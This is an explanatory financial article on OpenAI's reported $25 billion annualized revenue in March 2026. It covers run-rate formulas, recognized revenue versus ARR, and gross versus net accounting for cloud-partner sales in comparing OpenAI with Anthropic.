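# OpenAI's $25 billion annualized revenue in March 2026: what the figure means and how it compares with Anthropic's

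## What was reported on March 4, 2026

On March 4, 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue at the end of February. Annualized revenue, also called a run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI had not taken in $25 billion over any twelve months. Its annualized revenue had risen 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025.

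The story also reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had recently topped $19 billion in annualized revenue. That was about double its level at the end of 2025 and 36% above its level two weeks before. OpenAI was still larger by this measure, but its lead had shrunk from about $12 billion in December to about $6 billion.

### Who stood behind the numbers

The reporter, Sri Muppidi, attributed the $25 billion figure to one unnamed person "familiar with the figure", and the 17% growth from $21.4 billion to that person and a second one. The second person indirectly supports the $25 billion figure, because 17% growth from $21.4 billion comes to about that amount. But two people who have seen the same internal number don't provide independent measurements of it. If OpenAI counted something too generously, both would have repeated the inflated figure.

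Reuters covered the report, and newspapers including The Standard in Hong Kong ran its story. The story added no evidence for the figure, because Reuters could not verify it and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

There was more evidence for the Anthropic figure. Bloomberg had reported the same $19 billion a day earlier, also from unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion*. When Anthropic announced a funding round on February 12, it put its run rate at $14 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The rise from $14 billion to $19 billion is 36%, so the February figure is very probably the "two weeks ago" in Muppidi's story. In April the company announced that it had passed $30 billion, which Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compared with the $19 billion of early March. The leaked $19 billion falls between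 the two figures Anthropic published, so it is at least in the right range.

### The two companies and who pays them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a research preview, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026). People type questions or requests, and the program answers, drafts, summarizes or makes images. Most users pay nothing. Five days before the leak, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Another 9 million people used ChatGPT for work on accounts that a business paid for.

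The other relevant OpenAI product is Codex, a coding agent that takes a task described in plain language and writes, reviews and ships the code for it. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists it as part of every ChatGPT plan, with usage limits that vary by plan. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users at the end of February, more than triple the number at the start of the year.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Claude is the name of both its models and the assistant that runs on them, and Claude Code is its counterpart to Codex. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page, the tool reads a customer's existing code, makes changes across many files, runs the tests and delivers the finished work. Anthropic opened it to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, it accounted for more than $2.5 billion, or over a sixth, of the company's $14 billion run rate.

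OpenAI was still mostly a consumer company when it crossed $25 billion, while Anthropic has nearly always sold mainly to enterprises, meaning businesses and other organizations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that enterprises made up 80% of its business, according to PYMNTS. In its funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that enterprises accounted for "more than 40%" of its revenue by the end of March and predicted that enterprise revenue would match consumer revenue by the end of the year.

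Customers of both companies pay in three main ways: by individual subscription, by business seat or by use.

Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists the US prices as of January 2026: $8 for Go, which mostly adds more messages, uploads and images than the free version; $20 for Plus, which adds the stronger reasoning models and Codex; and $200 for Pro, which offers full access to the most powerful model. Anthropic sells a similar range of plans and includes Claude Code, its coding tool, only in the paid ones.

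Businesses buy ChatGPT by the seat, which OpenAI describes on its help pages as paid capacity in a shared workspace, separate from the employee who uses it. The workspace owner can assign a seat to whoever needs it. In the second half of 2026, a premium ChatGPT seat cost $125 a month, or $100 a month with annual billing, and a workspace needed at least two seats of any type. Large organizations negotiate their own price with OpenAI's sales team.

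Usage-based payments come mostly through the API, which lets businesses use a model in their own software. A bank with a customer-service assistant built on an OpenAI model, for example, sends each customer's question through the API and pays by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word. OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute by the end of March.

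Coding tools are sold both by subscription and by usage. Anthropic's *Your code's new collaborator* listed Claude Code as available either within a subscription or at token prices, and by mid-2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* page included a Codex plan for businesses that charged only for use, with no seat fee. Advertising in ChatGPT had barely started. At the end of March, OpenAI put the ad pilot's annualized revenue at just over $100 million, about 0.4% of $25 billion.

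The $25 billion includes both subscription and usage-based revenue, and the mix affects how reliable it is as an annualized figure. Subscriptions and paid seats will bring in about the same amount next month unless customers cancel, but a company that pays by the token can double its spending in a week or stop.

### Checking the figure against OpenAI's own statements

The report's figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025 fits what OpenAI had already published. On January 18, Friar gave the company's annualized revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and "$20B+" in 2025.

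The official figures also provide a limited check on The Information's earlier reporting. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, by its reporters Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $1.6 billion in late 2023. Friar later gave $2 billion for that year, in whole billions, which is consistent with the leaked figure but too round to confirm it precisely.

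The best public check on the $25 billion figure came on March 31, when OpenAI announced on its website that it had closed its latest funding round. The company wrote, "We are now generating $2B in revenue per month." That annualizes to $24 billion, within 4% of the leaked figure.

However, the $2 billion figure is too rounded to settle the matter. An annualized $25 billion is $2.08 billion a month. (OpenAI annualizes by multiplying revenue from a four-week period by 13, The Information reported in a follow-up, which makes it $1.92 billion per four weeks.) Both round to $2 billion, but so does December's level of $21.4 billion a year, or $1.78 billion a month. The March statement is therefore consistent with OpenAI not having grown at all since the new year.

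OpenAI may also have been rounding freely in that passage. One sentence earlier, it stated that by the end of 2024 it was generating $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, whereas Friar had given $6 billion for 2024. Perhaps OpenAI's figure was closer to an average for the year and Friar's to the level at its end. Either way, these are milestones for a press announcement, not precise figures. The statement does rule out a large error in the leaked figure, because OpenAI could not sensibly have written "$2B" if the true annual pace had been $15 billion or $35 billion.

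First-quarter figures published in May allow a more precise check. OpenAI's recognized revenue, meaning the revenue it recorded for the period under US accounting rules, was about $5.7 billion for January through March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. That is $1.9 billion a month, or an annual pace of about $23 billion, which is between the December and February levels.

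The quarterly figure is slightly lower than one would expect. If OpenAI's annualized revenue rose steadily from $21.4 billion to $25 billion by the end of February and stayed there through March, the quarter should have brought in nearly $5.9 billion, about 3% more than reported. Rounding could explain some of the gap, and annualized and recognized revenue need not match exactly. The quarterly figure is good evidence that the leaked February figure was about right, and weak evidence that any error in it was on the high side.

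The check is not fully independent, because both reports of the $5.7 billion figure rely on The Information. PYMNTS took the figure from a story in The Information that cited two people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* also relies on The Information, but there the figure came from documents that OpenAI had shared with its shareholders, which are better evidence than recollection.

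Subscriber numbers offer a very rough check on the figure. If enterprise revenue was a little over 40% of the total, consumers accounted for a little under $15 billion of the $25 billion. Spread over 50 million subscribers, that is just under $25 a month each. Plus cost $20, Go cost $8 or less, and Pro cost $200, so that average is possible only if a fair number of subscribers were on Pro. OpenAI reported "more than 50 million" subscribers, so the average could be somewhat lower.

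### Why a private company's leaked figure mattered

Publicly traded companies must publish their accounts every quarter, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in March 2026, so reporters could not look up their revenue in this way. During an earlier funding round, Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI "does not disclose its financial results" and had to rely on leaked figures from a New York Times report, which put revenue at $300 million in August 2024 and projected $11.6 billion for the following year. Fortune used that projection and OpenAI's official valuation to calculate that investors were valuing the company at 13 times its future revenue.

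By 2026 both companies were announcing some figures themselves, usually when they raised money. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic's announced run rates were credible because lying to investors who had just put in billions would be securities fraud, and the real figures would come out anyway once the company filed to go public. This is a good argument for announced figures, but it applies only partly to a figure that an unnamed person gives a reporter, since no company vouches for it and the source can choose when to release it. On March 4 OpenAI had announced most of its funding round but not yet closed it, so a strong revenue figure was certainly welcome. Even so, later evidence suggests that the figure was close to the truth.

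The other reason for the interest was that both companies were expected to hold an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, wrote that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion. eWeek, in *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round*, expected it as soon as that year. Potential investors wanted to know how fast each company was growing and which was ahead, and run rates were most of the information available at the time.

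The public had to wait longer for OpenAI's financial statements than for Anthropic's. OpenAI filed for an IPO in June, a week after Anthropic, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, reported that the filing was confidential, which keeps the financial statements out of public view at that stage. Anthropic listed in November, while OpenAI had still not listed by early December. OpenAI's next widely reported revenue figure appeared then. It was about $50 billion annualized at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, also attributed that figure to unnamed sources, this time in the Wall Street Journal.

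## How annualized revenue is calculated

A company calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its revenue from a recent period. No accounting rule sets the length of that period or the multiplier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made slightly different choices.

### The two formulas

OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by multiplying four weeks of total revenue by 13, because 13 four-week periods make 52 weeks. Muppidi attributed this formula to one person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances in a later column for The Information.

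Anthropic multiplies its usage-based sales from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two. This description also comes from an unnamed person, who gave it to the Reuters Breakingviews columnist Karen Kwok. Willison (2026) quoted it in a blog post.

It makes sense to annualize subscriptions and usage differently. A monthly subscriber pays 12 times a year, so one month's subscription revenue times 12 gives a year's. Usage accumulates daily, and calendar months vary in length, so a company with constant daily sales sells about 10% less in February than in January. A 28-day window avoids this problem and always contains four of each weekday, which helps if customers use the product mostly at work.

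The formulas give similar results. Suppose a company sells $10 million of usage and $10 million of subscriptions in February. Anthropic's formula gives $130 million for usage plus $120 million for subscriptions, or $250 million. OpenAI's formula, applied to all $20 million, gives $260 million. Multiplying the month's revenue by 12 would give $240 million. The two companies' formulas differ most in February, because a four-week window then includes a full month of subscription fees. In a 31-day month, it includes only about nine-tenths of them, and the formulas nearly agree.

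OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are hard to compare largely because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. The choice of formula adds little to the difficulty.

### Times 12 or times 13

February 2026 had exactly 28 days, so if OpenAI's four-week period ended with the month, the $1.92 billion behind the $25 billion figure was February's revenue. Multiplying that revenue by 13 instead of 12 raises the annualized figure by 8.3%, from $23.1 billion to $25 billion.

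Early summaries of the March 4 story gave a different multiplier. According to the one in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12. That would be odd, since 12 four-week periods cover only 48 weeks. The $25 billion figure would also understate OpenAI's yearly pace, because four weeks of revenue would have been $2.08 billion, or about $27 billion a year.

Judging by first-quarter revenue, the later account is very probably right. If OpenAI's figures for December and February had both left out four weeks of the year, the quarter should have brought in about $6.4 billion. OpenAI recorded about $5.7 billion, which is much closer to the roughly $5.9 billion expected with a multiplier of 13.

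In 2024 Palazzolo and colleagues defined annualized revenue as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. In April 2026 Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, still described it that way, though he added "loosely speaking". A history of OpenAI's run rate compiled from news stories may therefore mix two formulas. An 8% error matters little for a company whose revenue has more than tripled in a year. It matters more for a comparison over two months, but the 17% growth from December to February is unaffected if OpenAI used the same formula both times.

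The $25 billion may have been slightly too high even with the right multiplier. If OpenAI assigned a full month of subscription fees to February and then multiplied by 13, it counted 13 monthly payments a year from subscribers who make 12. Consumers accounted for a little under $15 billion of the total, mostly through subscriptions, so the excess would be roughly $1 billion. Subtracting it would give about $24 billion, which matches OpenAI's own "$2B in revenue per month" over a year, and would roughly close the small gap between the run rate and first-quarter revenue. This is a guess, and if OpenAI spreads subscription fees evenly over the days of the year, there is no excess.

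### Other figures that get called revenue

Annualized revenue is easy to confuse with several other measures, and the differences between them are much larger than 8%.

Recognized revenue is the revenue a company records in its accounts as it delivers a service. Bookings are the full value of contracts signed in a period, including service the company won't deliver for years. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, was originally a software industry term for the yearly value of subscription contracts in force on a given day. It excluded one-time fees and anything else customers hadn't committed to keep buying.

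Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract for $36 million on February 1, 2026, with service starting that day and payment due once a year in advance. The same contract produces all of these figures:

| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Bookings in February | $36 million |
| ARR, in the older sense | $12 million |
| Cash received in February | $12 million |
| Recognized revenue for February | about $1 million |
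| Recognized revenue for 2026 | about $11 million |
| Annualized revenue at the end of February | $12 million or $13 million, depending on the multiplier |

For a company that sells only yearly contracts, ARR and annualized revenue are about the same, which is probably why people use the terms interchangeably. They can differ widely for OpenAI because businesses that pay by the token usually haven't committed to spending anything next month. Their spending counts towards annualized revenue but would not count towards ARR as software companies first used the term.

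Reporters still use the label "annual recurring revenue." On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion.

The missing $20 billion seems to have come from a forecast. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), the Financial Times reported that revenue was nearing $50 billion in September, and a day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. Somebody probably passed on the forecast as the current figure.

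Later reporting supports this reading. The run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November was roughly 20% below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI had therefore expected a little over $60 billion by then, so its run rate was not already close to $70 billion in September.

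Forecasts can also be for either a run rate or a full year's revenue. The $70 billion was the annualized run rate OpenAI hoped to reach by December. OpenAI has also projected about $35 billion in revenue for the whole of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible because the first annualizes the pace of sales expected by December, while the second totals revenue over the year.

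### How 2025 could be both $13 billion and $21 billion

The same thing happened in 2025. OpenAI recognized $13.07 billion in revenue that year, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, over 60% more than the revenue it recognized for the year.

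A company's annualized revenue and its actual revenue for the year can differ widely and both be correct. If a company sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December, it sells $78 million over the year. Its annualized revenue at the end of December is $12 million times 12, or $144 million. The annualized figure is higher because it is based only on December, the month with the highest sales.

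OpenAI's figures fit this pattern closely. Friar gave annualized revenue of $6 billion for 2024, or about $500 million a month. The December 2025 figure of $21.4 billion is about $1.78 billion a month. If monthly revenue had risen between those two levels by a constant percentage, about 11% a month, the total for 2025 would have been $12.8 billion, compared with $14.3 billion if it had risen by a constant dollar amount. The audited figure lies between these totals, closer to the first. *OpenAI’s Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses* also describes monthly revenue as approaching $2 billion by the end of the year.

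The audited revenue of $13.07 billion is a useful check on the run rates, which nobody outside the company verified. If OpenAI had seriously inflated its year-end run rate, its monthly revenue would have had to follow an unusual path during the year to add up to the audited total.

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion at the start of 2026 to about $50 billion in November. The midpoint of those figures, just under $36 billion, is also close to the $35 billion in revenue that the company projected for the full year.

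### When recent sales are a poor guide

All of this assumes that the recent period was a normal one. There are several ways in which it might not be.

Usage-based sales are the most obvious worry because customers can stop spending when their budgets run out. In *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok pointed to Uber, whose chief technology officer said the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April. Suppose a customer spends its $12 million budget evenly over four months. During those months, it adds about $36 million to its suppliers' combined annualized revenue. If it then stops, they get $12 million that year. Uber may well have found more money, as companies often do when employees like a tool, but annualized revenue includes that extra spending whether or not it happens.

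The effect can be large when many customers increase their spending at once. As Willison pointed out about Anthropic, a one-month burst of spending is multiplied by 12, so an extra $500 million adds $6 billion to the run rate.

A temporary problem can also lower the figure. OpenAI introduced new models on November 17, 2026, and a billing mistake gave most users a discount on their usage of GPT-6.2. On November 25 the company announced that it had fixed the problem and that subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on one version of the model and 25% faster on another, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a copy of a TechCrunch story. People who hit their limits sometimes buy extra credits or a bigger plan, and they had less reason to do so for about one of the four weeks that probably went into the November figure. Nobody has reported how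 much revenue OpenAI lost as a result, but the formula multiplied any loss by 13.

OpenAI's formula uses total revenue, so it includes one-time purchases. If a customer pays $10 million for a project that starts and finishes within the four weeks, the annualized figure rises by $130 million. ARR in the older sense would exclude that payment. One-time purchases probably made up little of the $25 billion in February, when most of the business was subscriptions and API usage.

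Seasonal effects are harder to judge, because when a company is growing this fast, it is very hard to tell a seasonal dip from a temporary slowdown. The critic Ed Zitron, in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At (2025), expected ChatGPT subscriptions to fall in the summer, when students cancel. That's plausible, but the reported run rate rose from $10 billion in June 2025 to at least $12 billion by the end of July, so any summer dip was smaller than the growth. Anthropic may have had a slow summer in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions several possible explanations, including claims that usage drops in the third quarter and that customers disliked several of its models.

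### The Cyber Monday advertising figure

Annualizing revenue from an unusually busy period can mislead. The clearest example came in early December 2026, when Friar said at an industry event that ChatGPT's advertising business had a $3 billion annualized run rate after a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30. The run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $1 billion in August, EconoTimes reported.

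A run rate of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day. For Cyber Monday alone to lift a four-week figure from $2 billion to $3 billion, OpenAI would have had to sell more than $80 million of ads that day, about 15 times the usual amount, which isn't believable. Even if the increase were spread over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, sales on each day would have had to be nearly four times the usual amount. Friar's figure is almost certainly extrapolated from Cyber Monday itself, or at most a few days around it.

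If the extra $1 billion of run rate that OpenAI reported was based on Cyber Monday alone, the company earned about $2.7 million more than usual that day. The figure would be an accurate forecast only if OpenAI earned as much every day as it did on Cyber Monday.

The same spike distorts the company-wide figure much less. An extra $2.7 million in a four-week total, times 13, adds about $36 million, which is negligible next to $50 billion. Both numbers are called "annualized revenue", so a reader who sees only the label can't tell which calculation produced them.

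### The case against the measure

Zitron's newsletter made the fullest case against annualized revenue in the summer of 2025. The measure is not part of US accounting rules. It can mean revenue from a calendar month or any 30-day period, multiplied by 12, so a company can pick its best 30 days. Zitron wrote that some startups even move the start dates of contracts to raise the figure. Annualized revenue usually doesn't account for customers who cancel. Zitron argued that companies share or leak the figure, often while raising funds, because it sounds like money they will make that year.

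Much of this criticism is right. In December 2026 OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. Forlini called run rate an informal measurement that can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI raised $8.3 billion in the same week as one of the leaks Zitron complained about, and the $25 billion leak also came during a funding round.

Zitron's most suspicious example, though, may have an innocent explanation. Around the end of July 2025, The Information put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $12 billion, and days later the New York Times put it at $13 billion. Zitron concluded that OpenAI must be manipulating the dates. But the two publications' sources could have started from the same $1 billion, with one multiplying it by 12 and the other by 13. There is no direct evidence of this, and ordinary growth plus rounding could also explain most of the gap. Either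 way, the discrepancy is a reason to publish the formula, but only weak evidence of deception.

Zitron's own calculations also support the leaked run rates. Zitron estimated OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.6 billion, working almost entirely from reported run rates and assuming steady growth to fill in the missing months. The audited figure was $3.7 billion. For 2025, Zitron had only seven months of reports and extended the latest growth rate to get $11.9 billion. The accounts, which The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) credits Zitron with obtaining, show $13.07 billion, so the estimate was 9% too low. If the run rates had been badly inflated, the estimates should have been too high.

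Zitron also dismissed a report that Anthropic might reach $9 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025. Anthropic later reported about $9 billion for that date, in an announcement that Willison quotes.

### The case for it

The main argument for annualized revenue is that a yearly total is badly out of date for a company whose revenue doubles in months. In March 2026, OpenAI's latest full-year revenue was $13.07 billion, for 2025, which was about half its annualized revenue of $25 billion.

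Anthropic is a more extreme case. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was over $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. A total for the previous twelve months would mostly have covered a period when the company was much smaller.

Multiplying a whole quarter's revenue by four is a reasonable compromise. It gives the company less room to pick a good month, and anyone can check the figure once the company publishes its accounts. But for a growing company, the result reflects the pace in the middle of the quarter, about six weeks before the quarter ends. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* warned of this by comparing Anthropic's second-quarter pace of about $46 billion a year with a source's figure of more than $65 billion for its run rate at the end of July. July must therefore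 have been far stronger than the second quarter.

The warning was reasonable, but quarterly revenue supported both figures. In May, midway through the second quarter, Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion, almost exactly what the quarter's revenue implied. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, which is an annual pace of $67 billion, so July's $65 billion did not come from an unusually high month. However, the $65 billion figure gave no sign that growth was about to slow sharply.

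Choosing a period cautiously can also produce errors. In May, Kwok suggested "conservatively" annualizing Anthropic's actual and expected revenue for the first half of the year, and got about $31 billion. Anthropic took in more than half that amount in the third quarter alone.

Peers objected that annualized revenue is not exactly what investors need to know, and wanted both companies to go public so that they would have to publish proper accounts. That seems right for investors, who need to know about costs and which customers will stay. But multiplying four weeks' revenue by 13 is one of the best ways to measure how much a company is selling now. If sales keep growing, the result understates revenue over the following twelve months, as the $25 billion figure did. If sales level off, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, it is about right. It overstates that revenue only if sales fall, which neither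 company had reported by early December 2026.

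## Counting sales made through cloud partners

A business can buy access to Claude or an OpenAI model directly from the company that made it, or through a cloud partner such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which sells AI models to businesses that already rent its computers. Through a partner, the customer avoids setting up another supplier, and the AI company reaches buyers it would otherwise have to find itself. The partner keeps part of the price.

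In March 2026, Anthropic counted the full price of sales made through cloud partners as revenue (gross counting). OpenAI counted only its share of the price on sales through Microsoft's cloud (net counting). Net counting would have lowered Anthropic's figures by about 8%, while gross counting would have raised OpenAI's by up to a third. How far OpenAI led in the spring, and whether it still led by April, therefore depends partly on the accounting method.

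### Principal and agent

US accounting rules limit the company's choice. Under ASC 606, the standard for revenue from contracts with customers, the amount a company records depends on its role in the sale. A principal provides the service and records the full price, while an agent arranges for another company to provide it and records only its fee.

A company is the principal if it controls the service before the customer gets it. Access to an AI model involves no physical stock to inspect, so accountants look for other signs of control. They consider whether the company is mainly responsible for delivering the service, whether it has committed money to goods or capacity that it might not be able to sell, and whether it can set the price. None of these is decisive alone, and an agent sometimes has a say over the price too.

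In one of the standard's examples, a website lets shoppers buy from outside suppliers, who ship the goods, and keeps a 10% commission. The website is an agent, so it records $10 in revenue on a $100 purchase. In another example, a company buys airline tickets in bulk, has to pay for them whether or not it resells them, and sets its own prices. That company is the principal, so it records the full ticket price as revenue, even though the airline provides the flight.

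So the maker of a product isn't always the principal in a sale. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centers and sells them to its own customers as part of Azure, its cloud service. That makes Microsoft look like the principal, and OpenAI roughly like an author who gets a royalty on each book. OpenAI takes the same view of Azure, according to The Decoder, while Anthropic considers itself the main provider even when a customer comes through a cloud company.

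Both positions can be correct. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also describes both treatments as permissible. Someone who hasn't read the contracts can judge little more than whether a company's treatment is plausible.

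### Following $100 through the books

Suppose a customer spends $100 on an AI model. Here is what the developer records, depending on who sells it:

| Sale | Revenue recorded | Partner's share shown as a cost | Left for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI model sold by Azure (terms until about April 2026) | $20 | none | $20 |
| Claude sold through Amazon or Google | $100 | about $16 | about $84 |
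| ChatGPT or API access sold by OpenAI itself | $100 | $20, to Microsoft | $80 |

On the Azure sale, Microsoft collected the $100 and passed on $20, which OpenAI recorded as revenue. If OpenAI had counted the sale gross, it would have recorded $100 of revenue and an $80 cost. On the Claude sale, Anthropic records the $100 as revenue and puts the partner's $16 share under sales and marketing costs. The $16 is an average for 2025 that Reuters calculated, as reported in its story *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, carried by KSL.

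Two 20% payments between OpenAI and Microsoft are easy to confuse. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, including revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI doesn't deduct its payment to Microsoft from the revenue it reports. At an annualized $25 billion, that payment would be about $5 billion a year, and it belongs with OpenAI's costs.

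The developer keeps the same amount of money whether it counts sales gross or net, but the choice matters because investors often value fast-growing companies at a multiple of revenue. At 20 times revenue, for example, the Claude sale in the table adds $2,000 to Anthropic's valuation under gross counting and $1,680 under net counting. An investor who knows about the difference can correct for it if the company has disclosed its partners' cut.

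The choice also matters far more for a developer that keeps only a small share of each sale. Counting gross multiplied OpenAI's revenue from an Azure sale by five, but it raises Anthropic's revenue from a cloud sale by only about 19%, because Anthropic keeps most of the price.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue this affects

In September 2026 Reuters obtained a confidential draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's IPO. The draft put sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds at $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's public filing a month later gave a share of 48% for the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported. With the revenue totals from the same filing, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn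 of revenue*, lists, the growth of this channel looks like this:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud partners | Sales through cloud partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

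Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for sales made through them in 2025. That is 16% of those sales and just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. If the partners' cut was the same share of total revenue in the first half of 2026, it came to about $1.25 billion, and subtracting it would have reduced revenue for the half from $16.3 billion to about $15 billion.

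This agrees with a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who told Axios that net counting would lower the company's figure by 6% to 10%. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. Axios concluded that accounting could explain only a small part of the $25 billion gap, since Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead after the adjustment.

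According to the draft, Anthropic counts gross because it considers itself the principal, since it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service, 龙 reported. Some other details in the draft support this. At least some customers who buy through a cloud partner have a contract directly with Anthropic, and the partner collects the money on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. In the standard's website example, the outside suppliers are responsible for the goods and the site only takes a commission. If Anthropic's contracts are as the draft describes, Amazon and Google are closer to the website, and Anthropic is closer to the suppliers.

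Anthropic's case seems fairly strong on the available evidence, though a customer who finds Claude in Amazon's catalog, uses it through an Amazon account and pays Amazon's bill may well think of Amazon as the seller. The cloud companies also supply much of the computing power, but that doesn't make them the principal, just as a shop's landlord isn't the principal when the shop sells a coat.

Anthropic also had to clear a review of its accounts by SEC staff, who can question how a company counts its revenue, before it could list. Its 2025 revenue total was the same in the September draft as in the October 26 filing, so if the staff objected to gross counting, they had not made Anthropic restate its revenue between those two versions. The November listing was not an endorsement, since the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has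 not approved the shares or passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. The staff's correspondence with Anthropic should become public, but the SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

### The Dresser memo

OpenAI had attacked gross counting months before any of these documents appeared. In April 2026 its new chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote an internal memo, much of it about Amazon, that soon leaked. She told staff that demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon's cloud was "frankly staggering" and that Microsoft had held the company back, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

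Dresser also argued that Anthropic was smaller than it looked. Together with the comparison that Gizmodo drew from it, the argument goes like this:

1. Anthropic's annualized revenue is supposedly about $30 billion.
2. That figure includes the shares of the price that go to Amazon and Google.
3. Anthropic should use net figures instead.
4. Its run rate is overstated by about $8 billion.
5. So Anthropic is really at about $22 billion, behind OpenAI's roughly $24 billion.

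The starting figure is correct, since Anthropic had announced that month that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Anthropic does count sales through cloud partners gross, and has never hidden it.

The claim that Anthropic should count these sales net is much more doubtful. Under ASC 606 a principal should record the full price, so net counting would be a mistake if Anthropic is the principal. The complaint is also awkward coming from OpenAI, which pays Microsoft a fifth of its revenue and, quite properly, doesn't subtract that from the figure it reports. Amazon and Google do bring in some of Anthropic's customers, while Microsoft doesn't bring in ChatGPT's subscribers, but finding the customer doesn't make a company the principal.

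After Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that gross counting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and records gross revenue because it is the principal, 龙 wrote. This reply answers the charge of improper accounting but doesn't include the size of the adjustment, which investors could reasonably want when comparing the companies.

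Dresser's $8 billion adjustment is too large. If 48% of a $30 billion run rate came through cloud partners and they kept 16% of those sales, their share was about $2.3 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue had come through cloud partners, a 16% cut would be only $4.8 billion. For the partners' share to reach $8 billion, Amazon and Google would have had to keep about 56% of the sales made through them.

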